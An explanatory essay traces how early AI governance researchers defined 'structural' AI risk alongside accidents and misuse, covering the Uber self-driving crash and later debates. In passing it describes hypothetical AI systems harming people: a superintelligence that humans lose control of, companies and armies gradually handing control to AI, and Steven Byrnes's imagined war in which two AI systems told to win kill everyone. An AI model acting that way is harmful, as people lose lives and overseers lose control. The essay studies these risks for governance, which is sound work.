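# Structural Risk in Early AI Governance Research, 2017–2019

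## How AI risks were sorted in 2016–2018

AI governance is the study of how people and institutions can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. It became a named research field in about 2017, when a small group of scholars, most of them at or near the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began to ask how governments, companies and publics would respond to AI systems far more capable than those of the day. They inherited a division of AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses a system to do harm. Between 2017 and 2019, several of these scholars came to think that this division missed a large part of the problem, because harm can also arise when the systems work properly and nobody intends harm. They called such harm "systemic" at first and later "structural".

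### A field of about a dozen people

The institutions were new. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) traces its origins to a research group on the global politics of AI, started at Yale in 2016, and the Governance of AI Program, started at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war and peace, founded the Centre in 2018. In an interview published that May, he put the group at "almost a dozen" people (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*).

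There was not much more long-term research outside Oxford. In his 2017 career guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, Miles Brundage, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that less than a tenth of all work on AI policy dealt with highly capable future systems, with the rest devoted to current issues such as driverless cars and drones. His "nearly comprehensive" list of places doing long-term research has eight entries, even in a version updated after 2017, and three are AI developers (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI).

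Even the field's name was unsettled. In September 2017, Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* used "AI strategy research" for the study of how humanity might best get through the arrival of advanced AI, including politics, economics, war and ethics. Flynn had adapted the definition from Dafoe and Luke Muehlhauser. Eleven months later, Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), the research agenda that gave the field much of its shape, defined "AI governance" in nearly the same words.

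In an earlier draft, which Flynn quoted, Dafoe used "AI governance" for only one of four parts of the field, which he explained by comparing them to building a city. In this comparison, the technical landscape covers things like the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers what developers, residents and businesses each want, and how they might harm one another in pursuing it. AI governance is the master plan, and AI policy is the drafting of the rules. By August 2018 "AI governance" had become the term for the whole field, so in a text from 2017 it can mean either the field or that one part.

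### Safety and strategy

In a 2017 talk in Boston, Dafoe gave the clearest early account of how this work related to technical research. His audience came from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them cared most about risks that could end or permanently cripple civilization. Dafoe told them that AI researchers, in a survey he had helped run, gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level machine intelligence, such as human extinction. He saw two broad ways to reduce this risk. The first was AI safety, in which computer scientists and mathematicians build systems that are unlikely to misbehave. The second was AI strategy, which covered arms races, the military balance, the economic position of countries without a company like Google, and the design of institutions to govern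 the technology.

Dafoe's talk used two names for the central technical problem, "the control problem" and "the value alignment problem". These are different ideas, and much of the later debate depends on the distinction. An AI system is *aligned* with a person or group when it pursues what they actually want. People have *control* of a system when it does what they intend and they can correct it or switch it off. Neither definition specifies whose wishes count. An audience member doubted that anyone could solve alignment in a couple of years when philosophers had argued for millennia about what is good. Dafoe replied that he had meant the narrower question of whether a single person who knows what they want can build a machine that advances those interests. Whether everyone could agree on what to build was a separate, political question.

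One conjecture linking the two halves of the field was that alignment is not especially hard if developers have time to test the finished system, much as drug companies test a compound before selling it, but close to impossible if they don't. *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe's slides for a 2017 workshop on machine learning and security, put the time needed at two years. Dafoe listed this conjecture as one possibility among several. Another entry on the same slide reads "Don't know", followed by a guess that safety might add anywhere from 10% to 1,000% to development costs.

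If the conjecture is even roughly right, a system's safety depends on whether its developers have the time and incentive to test it, and better algorithms alone will not provide either. Brundage made a similar point in a June 2017 interview, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017). He thought safety research was starting to produce concrete results, but that far less thought had gone into getting developers to use them when a rival might gain by skimping on safety.

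### Accidents and misuse

*Accident risk* is the risk of harm from an AI system behaving in ways its makers or users did not intend. The standard reference is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to move the discussion away from superintelligent machines and towards faults that engineers could study in existing systems. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

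"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorted accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective. Or the designer may know the right objective but find it impractical to check the system's behavior against it often enough, so that the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Or the objective may be correct, but the system may still behave badly because its training data were poor or because it met a situation unlike anything in training.

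"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its running example. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock the vase over, since going around takes longer and the reward doesn't account for vases. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot could still damage the electrical sockets or the walls. An objective that covers only one aspect of a room gives the robot no reason to protect anything else in it, and no designer can list everything that needs protecting.

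*Misuse risk* is the risk of harm from a person using an AI system unethically, in the clearest cases with malice. The main early text on it, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out of an Oxford workshop in February 2017 and appeared a year later with 26 authors. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and only cases in which someone deploys or compromises an AI system to undermine somebody else's security.

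"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) includes an invented scenario in which a cleaning robot kills a finance minister. The robot is the same make as the ministry's own cleaners. It enters the building's underground garage at night, follows two of them into a service elevator and parks among them. The next day it collects litter and sweeps corridors until it recognizes the minister, drives towards her and explodes. The attack involves no malfunction, because the robot does exactly what the person who bought it for cash at an office supply store wanted.

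The report's more general worry was that AI could make attacks cheaper. In spear phishing, an attacker writes to one chosen victim while posing as a friend or colleague. This works better than mass-mailed fraud but takes skilled labor, because someone has to research the victim and write a convincing message. An attacker who can automate the research and writing can target many people without making the messages less convincing.

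### What the two categories left out

The division of AI risks into accidents and misuse had caught on by February 2019, when *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called it "a prevailing approach in the field". The two categories don't cover every harm, even though any harm is either intended or unintended, because their definitions are narrower than that. An accident requires a system that departs from its designer's intentions, and malicious use requires a person who means to hurt someone. If cleaning robots work perfectly for honest owners and most of a city's cleaners lose their jobs as a result, neither definition applies.

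Brundage and colleagues explicitly excluded two kinds of threat from the scope of their report. The first was *indirect* threats to security, such as those that could come from mass unemployment or other second- and third-order effects of deploying AI in society. The second was *system-level* threats, which come from "the dynamic interaction between non-malicious actors". Their examples were a "race to the bottom" on AI safety between groups competing for an advantage, and conflicts that spiral out of control because of ever-faster autonomous weapons. They wrote that "such threats are real, important, and urgent" and need further study, but are beyond the scope of the document. Because this remark comes straight after the system-level examples, it is unclear whether it also applies to unemployment.

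This was a deliberate division of labor. Dafoe himself co-wrote the report, as did Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had both worked on the accidents paper. That earlier paper also limited its scope, listing the economic and social consequences of machine learning under "policy", as a related topic for other people. Each text had good reason to stay within its subject. But by early 2018 the field had a major text on accidents and another on misuse, and nothing comparable on the topics both had set aside.

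Economists and political scientists already had terms for most of the excluded material. An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. For example, an employer who automates saves on wages but does not pay for any unrest that follows if every other employer does the same. Amodei and colleagues came close to this idea when they wrote that avoiding a robot's side effects is a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. But their remedies changed only the robot's behavior, by penalizing it for changing its surroundings or teaching it what the people nearby want, and would not help a cleaner it replaced.

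The race to the bottom is a *collective action problem*, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. A developer that stops to test may lose to one that doesn't, so both skip the tests, though each would prefer that both run them.

Faster autonomous weapons create a *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they arm in response even if nobody wants to attack. The dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike. Beliefs alone can trigger it. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe pointed out that a government that thinks its rival sees AI as strategic has to worry about what the rival will do, even if the government itself does not see AI that way.

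Races and security dilemmas need at least two parties, so researchers asked early on whether advanced AI would lead to a *multipolar* world, in which many actors or AI systems hold power and none dominates, or a unipolar one, in which a single actor dominates.

In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, planned to make AI a priority. He divided the risks into misuse risks, accident risks and "other risks", by which he meant harm from the widespread use of AI rather than from any particular accident or misuse. His example was automation, which might worsen inequality and leave many people with worse jobs. He ranked this group below the other two because such changes would probably come gradually and leave time to respond, they were less likely to amount to a global catastrophe, and more people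 were already working on them. He added that the ranking could easily change. He also discussed racing, but as something that makes accidents more likely.

Karnofsky's reasons fit automation fairly well but fit the rest of the excluded material badly, because a nuclear crisis is neither gradual nor mild. Dafoe's 2017 slides nearly reverse the order. Under extreme challenges from near-term AI, Dafoe listed mass labor displacement, global AI oligopolies, surveillance, nuclear stability and military advantage, with "Accident/Emergent/Other Risks" at the end of a shared last line. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, he argued that "extreme systemic risks" could emerge even if AI research stopped at once and people merely added data, sensors and computing power to what existed. His list overlaps with misuse, since a ruler who uses AI to watch and repress citizens is plainly misusing it. But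 several items on it, including unemployment and unstable deterrence, can arise without misuse or malfunction.

The official *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, which grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley, also sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. According to *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, a summary by the policy institute IISD, effects on the labor market and on human autonomy count as systemic risks, while possible loss of control counts as a malfunction. The scheme has no obvious place for cases where people lose control because they are competing with one another through AI systems that do as they are told.

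Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the word "structural" for harm that arises because AI changes the incentives and environment people act in, or because existing incentives shape how people build and use AI.

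## What makes a risk structural

The term took about two years to settle. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe gave the idea one paragraph in the chapter on technical safety research. He observed that this research mostly looked at accidents, meaning bad outcomes from "a particular, intentionally designed, AI system". He said it neglected "AI systemic risks", which emerge from "a system of competing and cooperating agents" and which new forms of AI can amplify. The outcomes could be "very traditional". His example was a nuclear war that no government wants, which AI could make more likely by shifting the strategic balance before governments had developed the norms and institutions to cope.

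The idea was still loosely defined. A few lines later Dafoe wrote of "accident, misuse, and emergent risks", using a second name for systemic risks. He made reducing these risks a goal of AI safety, although engineers could do little about his nuclear example. He also listed as an accident the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs made about 20,000 erroneous trades and US financial markets suddenly lost about a trillion dollars in value. The crash would fit his definition of a systemic risk equally well, since it came from many programs trading at once.

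In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe dropped the word "systemic" without comment. They took "structural" from social scientists, who contrast the structure of a situation with *agency*, or what people choose to do within it. They mostly wrote about a "structural perspective", a set of questions to ask about a technology, and used "structural risks" only in their last paragraph. This perspective can also be applied to cases in the other two categories, so the same event can be an accident and still have structural causes.

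The noun "structural risk" soon became the usual term. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, a set of slides from about the same time, Dafoe used "Structural Risks from Artificial Intelligence" as a heading and listed eight sources of such risk, including competitive incentives, unclear responsibility and high uncertainty. The same eight items appear earlier in the slides as reasons AI will be hard to govern, which makes the category very broad. In 2020 Dafoe described structural risk as a third "lens", needed alongside accident and misuse.

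### The argument of 2019

Zwetsloot and Dafoe began by noting that harm often comes at the end of a long chain of causes. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents look at the last link, which is either the person who used the technology badly or the system that misbehaved. Their remedies also act on that link: ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for the culprits. They tend to miss opportunities to intervene earlier in the chain.

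The article then turns this into a counterfactual test of whether the harm would still have happened if one agent had been different. For misuse, the question is whether a malicious person could have done the harm with other motives or without access to the technology. For accidents, it is whether a more patient, competent or careful engineer would have prevented it. In both cases, changing one agent would greatly reduce the chance of harm. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations the risk would stay about the same however well any one agent behaved. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

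A hypothetical case shows how the test works. Ten companies are about to release similar AI systems, and each has skipped safety checks that would cut its chance of causing a disaster from 5% to 1%. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one company causes a disaster is about 40%. If one company runs the checks, the probability falls to about 38%. If all ten run them, it falls to about 10%. No company is malicious, and each can truthfully say that its own restraint would make little difference. The difference might be even smaller if the careful company's customers moved to the other nine.

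The test is a matter of degree, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe set no threshold for how much of the risk has to remain. They also did not specify what counts as one agent, which could be an engineer, a company or a whole state. That choice can change whether a risk counts as structural, as it does in their main example from AI.

To anticipate structural effects, they suggested asking whether a new technology might blur the line between defense and attack, which worsens security dilemmas. They also suggested asking whether it might create dangerous capabilities that spread easily, add to uncertainty and misunderstanding, or make a competition look winner-take-all. Other questions were whether it might create a trade-off between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance. Any of these effects can push sensible people towards dangerous choices.

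### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated the argument with Europe's railways, which on one prominent account helped cause the First World War. Armies depended on trains to mobilize, and the train schedules interlocked so closely that a government could not mobilize slowly or in part, and had to decide quickly whether to mobilize at all. The trains ran as designed, and the harm did not depend on anyone misusing them.

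To apply the test, suppose one government had been more patient in the summer of 1914. Its neighbors would still have had the same schedules and the same reasons to hurry. The patient government would have risked facing a mobilized army while its own soldiers were still at home. If the account is right, one cautious government would have reduced the danger only a little. A good remedy would have had to loosen the schedules or get several governments to wait together.

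Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. The example also depends on the claim, which they attributed to "many", that the war came largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty. If one government wanted a war, a different government in that country would have removed much of the danger, and the railways would mainly have affected how fast the war spread. The example therefore illustrates the concept well but is weak evidence that structural causes have brought about catastrophes.

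### Two directions

The structural perspective covers effects in two directions. In one, AI changes the structure in ways that push even competent, well-meaning decision-makers toward harmful or risky choices. A nuclear war could break out because AI had made one side's missiles easier to find, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Many analysts also worry that AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, which would give states more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis.

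The article's economic examples work in the same way. Markets may become monopolistic if AI brings increasing returns to scale, so that the biggest companies have the lowest costs. Employers may replace workers if AI makes machines better value. Privacy may erode if AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell. These examples are all conditional, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not estimate how likely any of them was. They wrote that the plausibility of the nuclear scenario "remains to be seen".

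In the other direction, existing structures affect how people build and use AI, so some harms that look like accidents or misuse have earlier causes in those structures. Dafoe's 2018 paragraph on systemic risk does not cover this direction, but elsewhere in the agenda he warned that misaligned AI would be much more dangerous if companies and countries were racing to build it. The 2019 article grouped such cases with unstable deterrence and unemployment.

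The remedy is to change the incentives for everyone at once. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do this through regulation and legal liability. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the main obstacle was regulators' lack of resources and expertise. Between countries, no authority can impose rules. They quoted Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". Work knew that such weapons could cause accidents, but a rival's use of them could still make the risk seem worth taking.

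For problems like this, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted international norms and institutions. These require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, and ways to monitor compliance and punish violations. They pointed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals can sometimes establish them. They also wanted historians and social scientists to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy, because many of them study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

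### The Uber crash

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of structure affecting AI was the death of Elaine Herzberg. On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing hit her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the poor vision systems of self-driving cars. But according to the article, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg in time for its emergency brakes to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched those brakes off because they feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. If this is right, the causes of the crash included the engineers' career worries and Uber's position in the market.

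The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official findings nine months after the article, in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The report's account of what the car detected is less favorable to Uber's software than the article's.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it repeatedly switched her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software did not use its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software did not determine that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

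By then, avoiding Herzberg would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to give the software time to rule out a false alarm or the human operator time to take over. When the pause ended, the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if this would only soften a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph. The commentators who blamed the vision system were therefore at least partly right.

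Zwetsloot and Dafoe's description of the brakes better fits a second system, the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Volvo simulated the crash 20 times with that system on, varying the pedestrian's movements slightly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Uber and Volvo gave a technical reason for disabling it: the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Uber said it had added the one-second pause because of false alarms. The investigators did not mention competitors or the chief executive.

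The evidence for those pressures comes from Business Insider, whose reporters interviewed seven current and former employees of the unit and saw internal documents. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to aim for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. The email gave safety as the reason, since a sudden maneuver might endanger other drivers, though the timing suggests a link to the product team's request. Some employees believed that the unit's leaders wanted a smooth ride to impress the chief executive. Others blamed teams that didn't know what the others were doing. Business Insider concluded only that a wish to please the boss may have been part of the motive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe stated this with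 more confidence.

The NTSB's findings provide a different reason to see the crash as structural. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two human operators per car to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. It filmed the operators but rarely checked the recordings. Its self-driving unit had no safety division, and the head of operations also served as safety manager without experience in that field. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

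The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It traced Uber's contributing failures to an "inadequate safety culture", and also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). This is close to the image Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used. Only one of the board's six recommendations was addressed to Uber. The others asked the federal government, Arizona and the national association of motor vehicle administrators to work towards rules for every developer.

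The counterfactual test gives a different result for each agent. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have prevented the crash or made it less severe. But simply hiring a different operator probably would not have helped much. The NTSB cited research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in automated systems, and Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018.

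Uber could have prevented Herzberg's death by being more careful. By December 2018 it had brought back the second operator, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In its own simulation of the crash, the updated software braked in time. For this death, the structural perspective mainly adds an explanation of why Uber behaved as it did. The wider danger to people on Arizona's roads came from every company testing there, and in November 2019 the state still allowed any of them to test as Uber had. One company's reforms did little to reduce that danger, so it fits the structural description much better than the crash does.

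### Three pictures of advanced AI

In 2020 Dafoe connected the three kinds of risk to how people imagine advanced AI. From the *superintelligence perspective*, the main concern is one or a few AI agents vastly more capable than humans, perhaps after a sudden jump in capability. Dafoe accepted that this would be enough to threaten humanity's survival, but thought that AI could also threaten it in other ways.

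On the *ecology perspective*, the world contains many kinds of AI systems. Some are agents, while others are more like services or corporations. Dafoe gave two examples. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, machine agents displace humans from the economy without a superintelligence ever taking over. Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" are many narrow systems, each superhuman at its own task, with no single general agent in charge.

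In the third picture, AI is a *general purpose technology*, like steam power, electricity or computers. The systems need not be agents, or even especially powerful. Ordinary improvements in sensors, data processing and robotics could lower workers' share of income, make repression cheaper and shift military power. Dafoe thought this picture was the closest of the three to how most economists and policy analysts see AI.

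Dafoe used the combustion engine to explain structural risk. Its harms include urban sprawl, strategic bombers, *blitzkrieg* (fast offensive warfare with tanks and trucks) and climate change. Dafoe argued that it is hard to blame any of these on one person's or group's negligence or malice, or to find a moment shortly before the harm when someone could have intervened. Climate change fits this description best, since no single driver or carmaker could have prevented it. *Blitzkrieg* fits badly, because particular leaders ordered the fast invasions that the engine made possible.

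The categories of accident and misuse fit the superintelligence scenario because it has an obvious point at which to intervene. Just before the builders switch the system on, better motives or more skill could still avert disaster. An ecology of many systems with many owners may have no such moment. With a general purpose technology, there is no particular system to worry about, and the harm comes from what millions of people do with it. That harm may also be uncertain, slow to appear and hard to write into contracts, and existing institutions may not be suited to managing the disruption.

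People's expectations about AI therefore affect where they think the work should focus. If a superintelligence is likely to emerge soon from rapid self-improvement, it makes sense to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it and help them with safety expertise and a good organizational culture. If the danger is spread over many scenarios, there are also many opportunities to reduce it, and the field needs people who understand nuclear deterrence, competition law or labor markets. Dafoe wanted the field to become a "metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, instead of an "isolated island".

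Dafoe also argued that structural changes should matter to readers who cared only about human extinction or similar disasters. Some of these changes might never cause such a disaster by themselves but could make one more likely, for instance by leaving democracies less able to agree on facts or by eroding human values through competition. The philosopher Toby Ord calls these "existential risk factors". Dafoe compared them to smoking, because someone who wants to prevent deaths from cancer may achieve more by discouraging smoking than by paying for chemotherapy.

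The three pictures are compatible, and even the first can involve structural causes. If a developer cut corners in a race to superintelligence and then lost control of its system, that would be an accident, but competition would have made it more likely.

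## Whether accident, misuse and structure can be kept apart

Some researchers doubted that accident, misuse and structure are separate kinds of risk, because competition can help cause accidents. Anyone who wants to use the categories to divide research money or legal duties needs to know whether the same disaster can fall into two of them.

### A cause or a kind of event

Sam Clarke, a researcher at GovAI, and Jess Whittlestone wrote *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) after noticing that people were using "structural risk" for several different ideas. They argued that structure is first of all a perspective, as in the 2019 article. One can ask how incentives made any risk more likely, including an engineer's blunder or a terrorist attack. On this reading, "structural" describes a kind of cause, and an event can have several causes.

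It then no longer makes sense to ask, for example, what share of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) is structural. Suppose that, of 100 possible disasters, 60 would not happen without competitive pressure and 70 would not happen with more careful engineers. The shares add up to 130% because at least 30 of the disasters need both causes. Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how much structural causes matter to a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. They allowed that someone could still define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, but warned that this category would have vague boundaries.

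Their definition of structural causes mentions only incentives, so it is narrower than the one in the 2019 article, where Zwetsloot and Dafoe also worried about technology that adds to uncertainty and misunderstanding. A government with good incentives may still mistake a rival's exercise for an attack because it has bad information.

Clarke and Whittlestone said that structure is a perspective, but they still named two groups of risks. The first, "AI risks with structural causes", includes the Uber crash, which they also called an accident. It also includes a case of misuse, in which researchers publish models for the sake of their reputations and other people then use the models to produce misinformation. The second group, "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", includes a nuclear war that becomes more likely because AI helps states find each other's missiles.

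Four of their eight examples could happen without malice or incompetence: the nuclear case, the spread of surveillance, the growth of monopolies, and a gradual handover of control to AI systems by companies and armies that could not otherwise compete. These examples are the best reason to keep structure as a third category, because it overlaps with accident and misuse but includes some risks that are neither.

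Clarke later became more skeptical. A reader objected to the post's description of the Uber crash, arguing that the engineers must have realized that disabling the brakes would probably make the car less safe. Clarke agreed that "can partly be described as an accident" would have been better wording, and added that the scheme now seemed mostly an "unnecessary/confusing abstraction". Clarke reasoned that things go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture. One could call a harm an accident if it came mostly from incompetence, misuse if mostly from malice and structural if mostly from incentives, but Clarke did not know what "mostly" would mean.

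The worry that accident, misuse and structure can't be kept apart is justified when a disaster needs two causes, since removing either would have prevented it and neither is obviously the main one. But Clarke's three causes are the same three categories in another form. He stopped sorting events into them and kept them as a checklist, which is close to what he and Whittlestone had originally recommended.

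### The argument about blame

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher who works on AI safety, argued in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023) that both words misrepresent how AI might destroy humanity. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have predicted the harm, which excuses people who should have foreseen it, including some who did. "Misuse" suggests that someone wanted the result. Krueger thought that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but that most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. He expected people to deploy AI recklessly unless governments regulate it, as with any technology whose harms fall largely on others.

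Krueger concluded that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He also recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer, although the post warns against this kind of claim. A version that avoids the problem is that better incentives would greatly reduce the danger in most of the scenarios that worry him.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that "structural" sounded to him much more like an excuse than "accident" did, because it suggests that the situation was at fault and not any particular person or organization. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He granted that "accident" does suggest blamelessness when nobody is deploying a technology or product.

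Krueger called this a good point. He still thought structural risk was often the better description of reality, but accepted that there might be a rhetorical case against the term. His remaining objection was that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful. He also conceded that the accident-misuse distinction had probably been a useful simplification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and said he objected less to either word than to treating the two as if they covered everything.

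He persuaded one of his main critics, Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, that accident and misuse do not cover everything. Byrnes still wanted to keep using "accident" for any bad outcome that follows when an AI does something its designers never wanted, however negligent they were. He pointed out that the official inquiry into the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame. As an example of a case that fits neither category, Byrnes imagined a war in which each side's generals tell a highly capable AI to win, even at the cost of enemy and bystander lives, and the two systems between them kill everyone. Each system did what its generals asked, and Byrnes would not necessarily call either side a bad actor.

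Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended human extinction. That is true, but the old categories are still inadequate, because each side intended its own system's actions but not what the two systems did together. A definition of "accident" that refers to one system and its designers does not clearly settle whether such a case is an accident.

### A rushed release

Suppose a company has built an AI agent that pays bills for other businesses. Its engineers warn that there is a 5% chance of a serious failure in the first year, and that three more months of testing would cut this to 1%. A rival will launch a similar product in two weeks. The executives read the warning and release the agent anyway. It sends thousands of payments to the wrong accounts, and several small suppliers go bankrupt.

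By the usual definition this is an accident, because the agent did something its makers did not intend. It is hardly misuse, since the customers used the product as advertised and the executives wanted it to work, though one could stretch the word to cover an unethical decision to deploy. Krueger would reject both labels. "A known side-effect is not an accident", he wrote to Byrnes. On Shah's account, the company had an accident and deserves the blame for it. Krueger and Shah disagree about how listeners will understand the word "accident", but they could still agree about what happened and whose fault it was. Neither offered evidence beyond examples and his own sense of how the word sounds.

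A commenter on Clarke and Whittlestone's post proposed borrowing a scale from the law, and Krueger included a similar one in his own post. The scale starts with intent, which roughly corresponds to misuse. Oblique intent is next, where someone knows that their action will have a harmful side effect, followed by recklessness, where they know that it may. Negligence means that they should have known that it might, and an accident is something they could not have been expected to foresee.

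The executives were reckless. If they had never asked the engineers, they would have been negligent. These terms are more informative than either old label, but they describe the state of mind at one company and leave out the rival. They may also be a poor way to warn people. Rob Bensinger, commenting on Krueger's post, pointed out that a researcher who hears about "recklessness risk" may not feel reckless at work and conclude that the warning is meant for someone else.

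To apply the counterfactual test from 2019, suppose first that the rival's agent is just as poorly tested and would have won the same customers. Had the company waited, the suppliers would have faced about the same 5% risk from the rival's product, so the risk is structural. If the rival had tested properly, waiting would have cut the risk to about 1%, and competition only explains why the executives were tempted not to wait. The same decision, made for the same reasons, can therefore pass or fail the test because of a fact about the rival that the executives may not know.

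The executives could have been reckless even if their restraint would not have made the suppliers safer. In that case, a court could rightly punish them while a regulator rightly concluded that replacing them would change little, and that only a testing rule binding both companies would help. Much of the dispute between Krueger and Shah comes from using one word to decide both who is to blame and how to prevent the harm.

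### How later classifications drew the lines

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists at Berkeley, classified risks to society by responsibility. They wanted a list that left nothing out, so they borrowed a method from safety engineers, who draw a tree of yes-or-no conditions so that every possible failure falls on some branch. They pointed out that this guarantees completeness but not usefulness, since one could also sort all risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month. They sorted risks by whose actions led to them, whether those people were acting as one, and whether they acted deliberately.

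Their first type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from automated processes for which no single institution is mainly responsible. They cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe for it and gave the 2010 flash crash as a real example. In one of their invented stories, a public algorithm predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past convicts lose work, and some begin to steal. The police also use it and investigate the unemployed more often. Each arrest becomes new data, which makes the next prediction worse for similar people. The algorithm's developers, the employers and the police all contribute to this cycle, though none of them intended to create it.

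The other five types depend on what a system's creators intended. One of them, "willful indifference", covers harm that creators knowingly allow as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence, and the rushed release fits it well. So for Critch and Russell, a harm with an identifiable culprit is not diffuse, no matter how much pressure competitors created. Their first type is therefore much narrower than the structural perspective of 2019, which also covered the pressure on Uber's engineers.

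Kilian (2024), a researcher at the Transformative Futures Institute, took the opposite approach in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*. The paper defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. It adopts Clarke and Whittlestone's two groups, which it calls "antecedent structural causes" and "antecedent AI system causes", and adds harmful feedback loops. In Kilian's example of a structural cause, an economic or geopolitical race leads a competitor to release an unsafe model before testing it thoroughly, a case almost identical to the rushed release.

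The feedback loops, which Kilian compared to submarine warfare in the First World War, are the useful addition. Before the war, all sides had considered unrestricted attacks on shipping unthinkable, but on Kilian's account one side's first use led the others to follow. A list of separate causes would leave out how each step changes the incentives for the next. Kilian admitted that it is often hard to say whether the technology or the structure came first.

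This definition is so broad that it leaves out very little. Kilian counted the use of AI to design a bioweapon as an AI system cause, although it is also the textbook case of misuse, and wrote that most AI risks have structural underpinnings. Kilian may well be right, but a category that includes most risks cannot help a funder decide what to fund. Kilian's practical proposals are therefore about method: scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises that follow interactions across all three groups.

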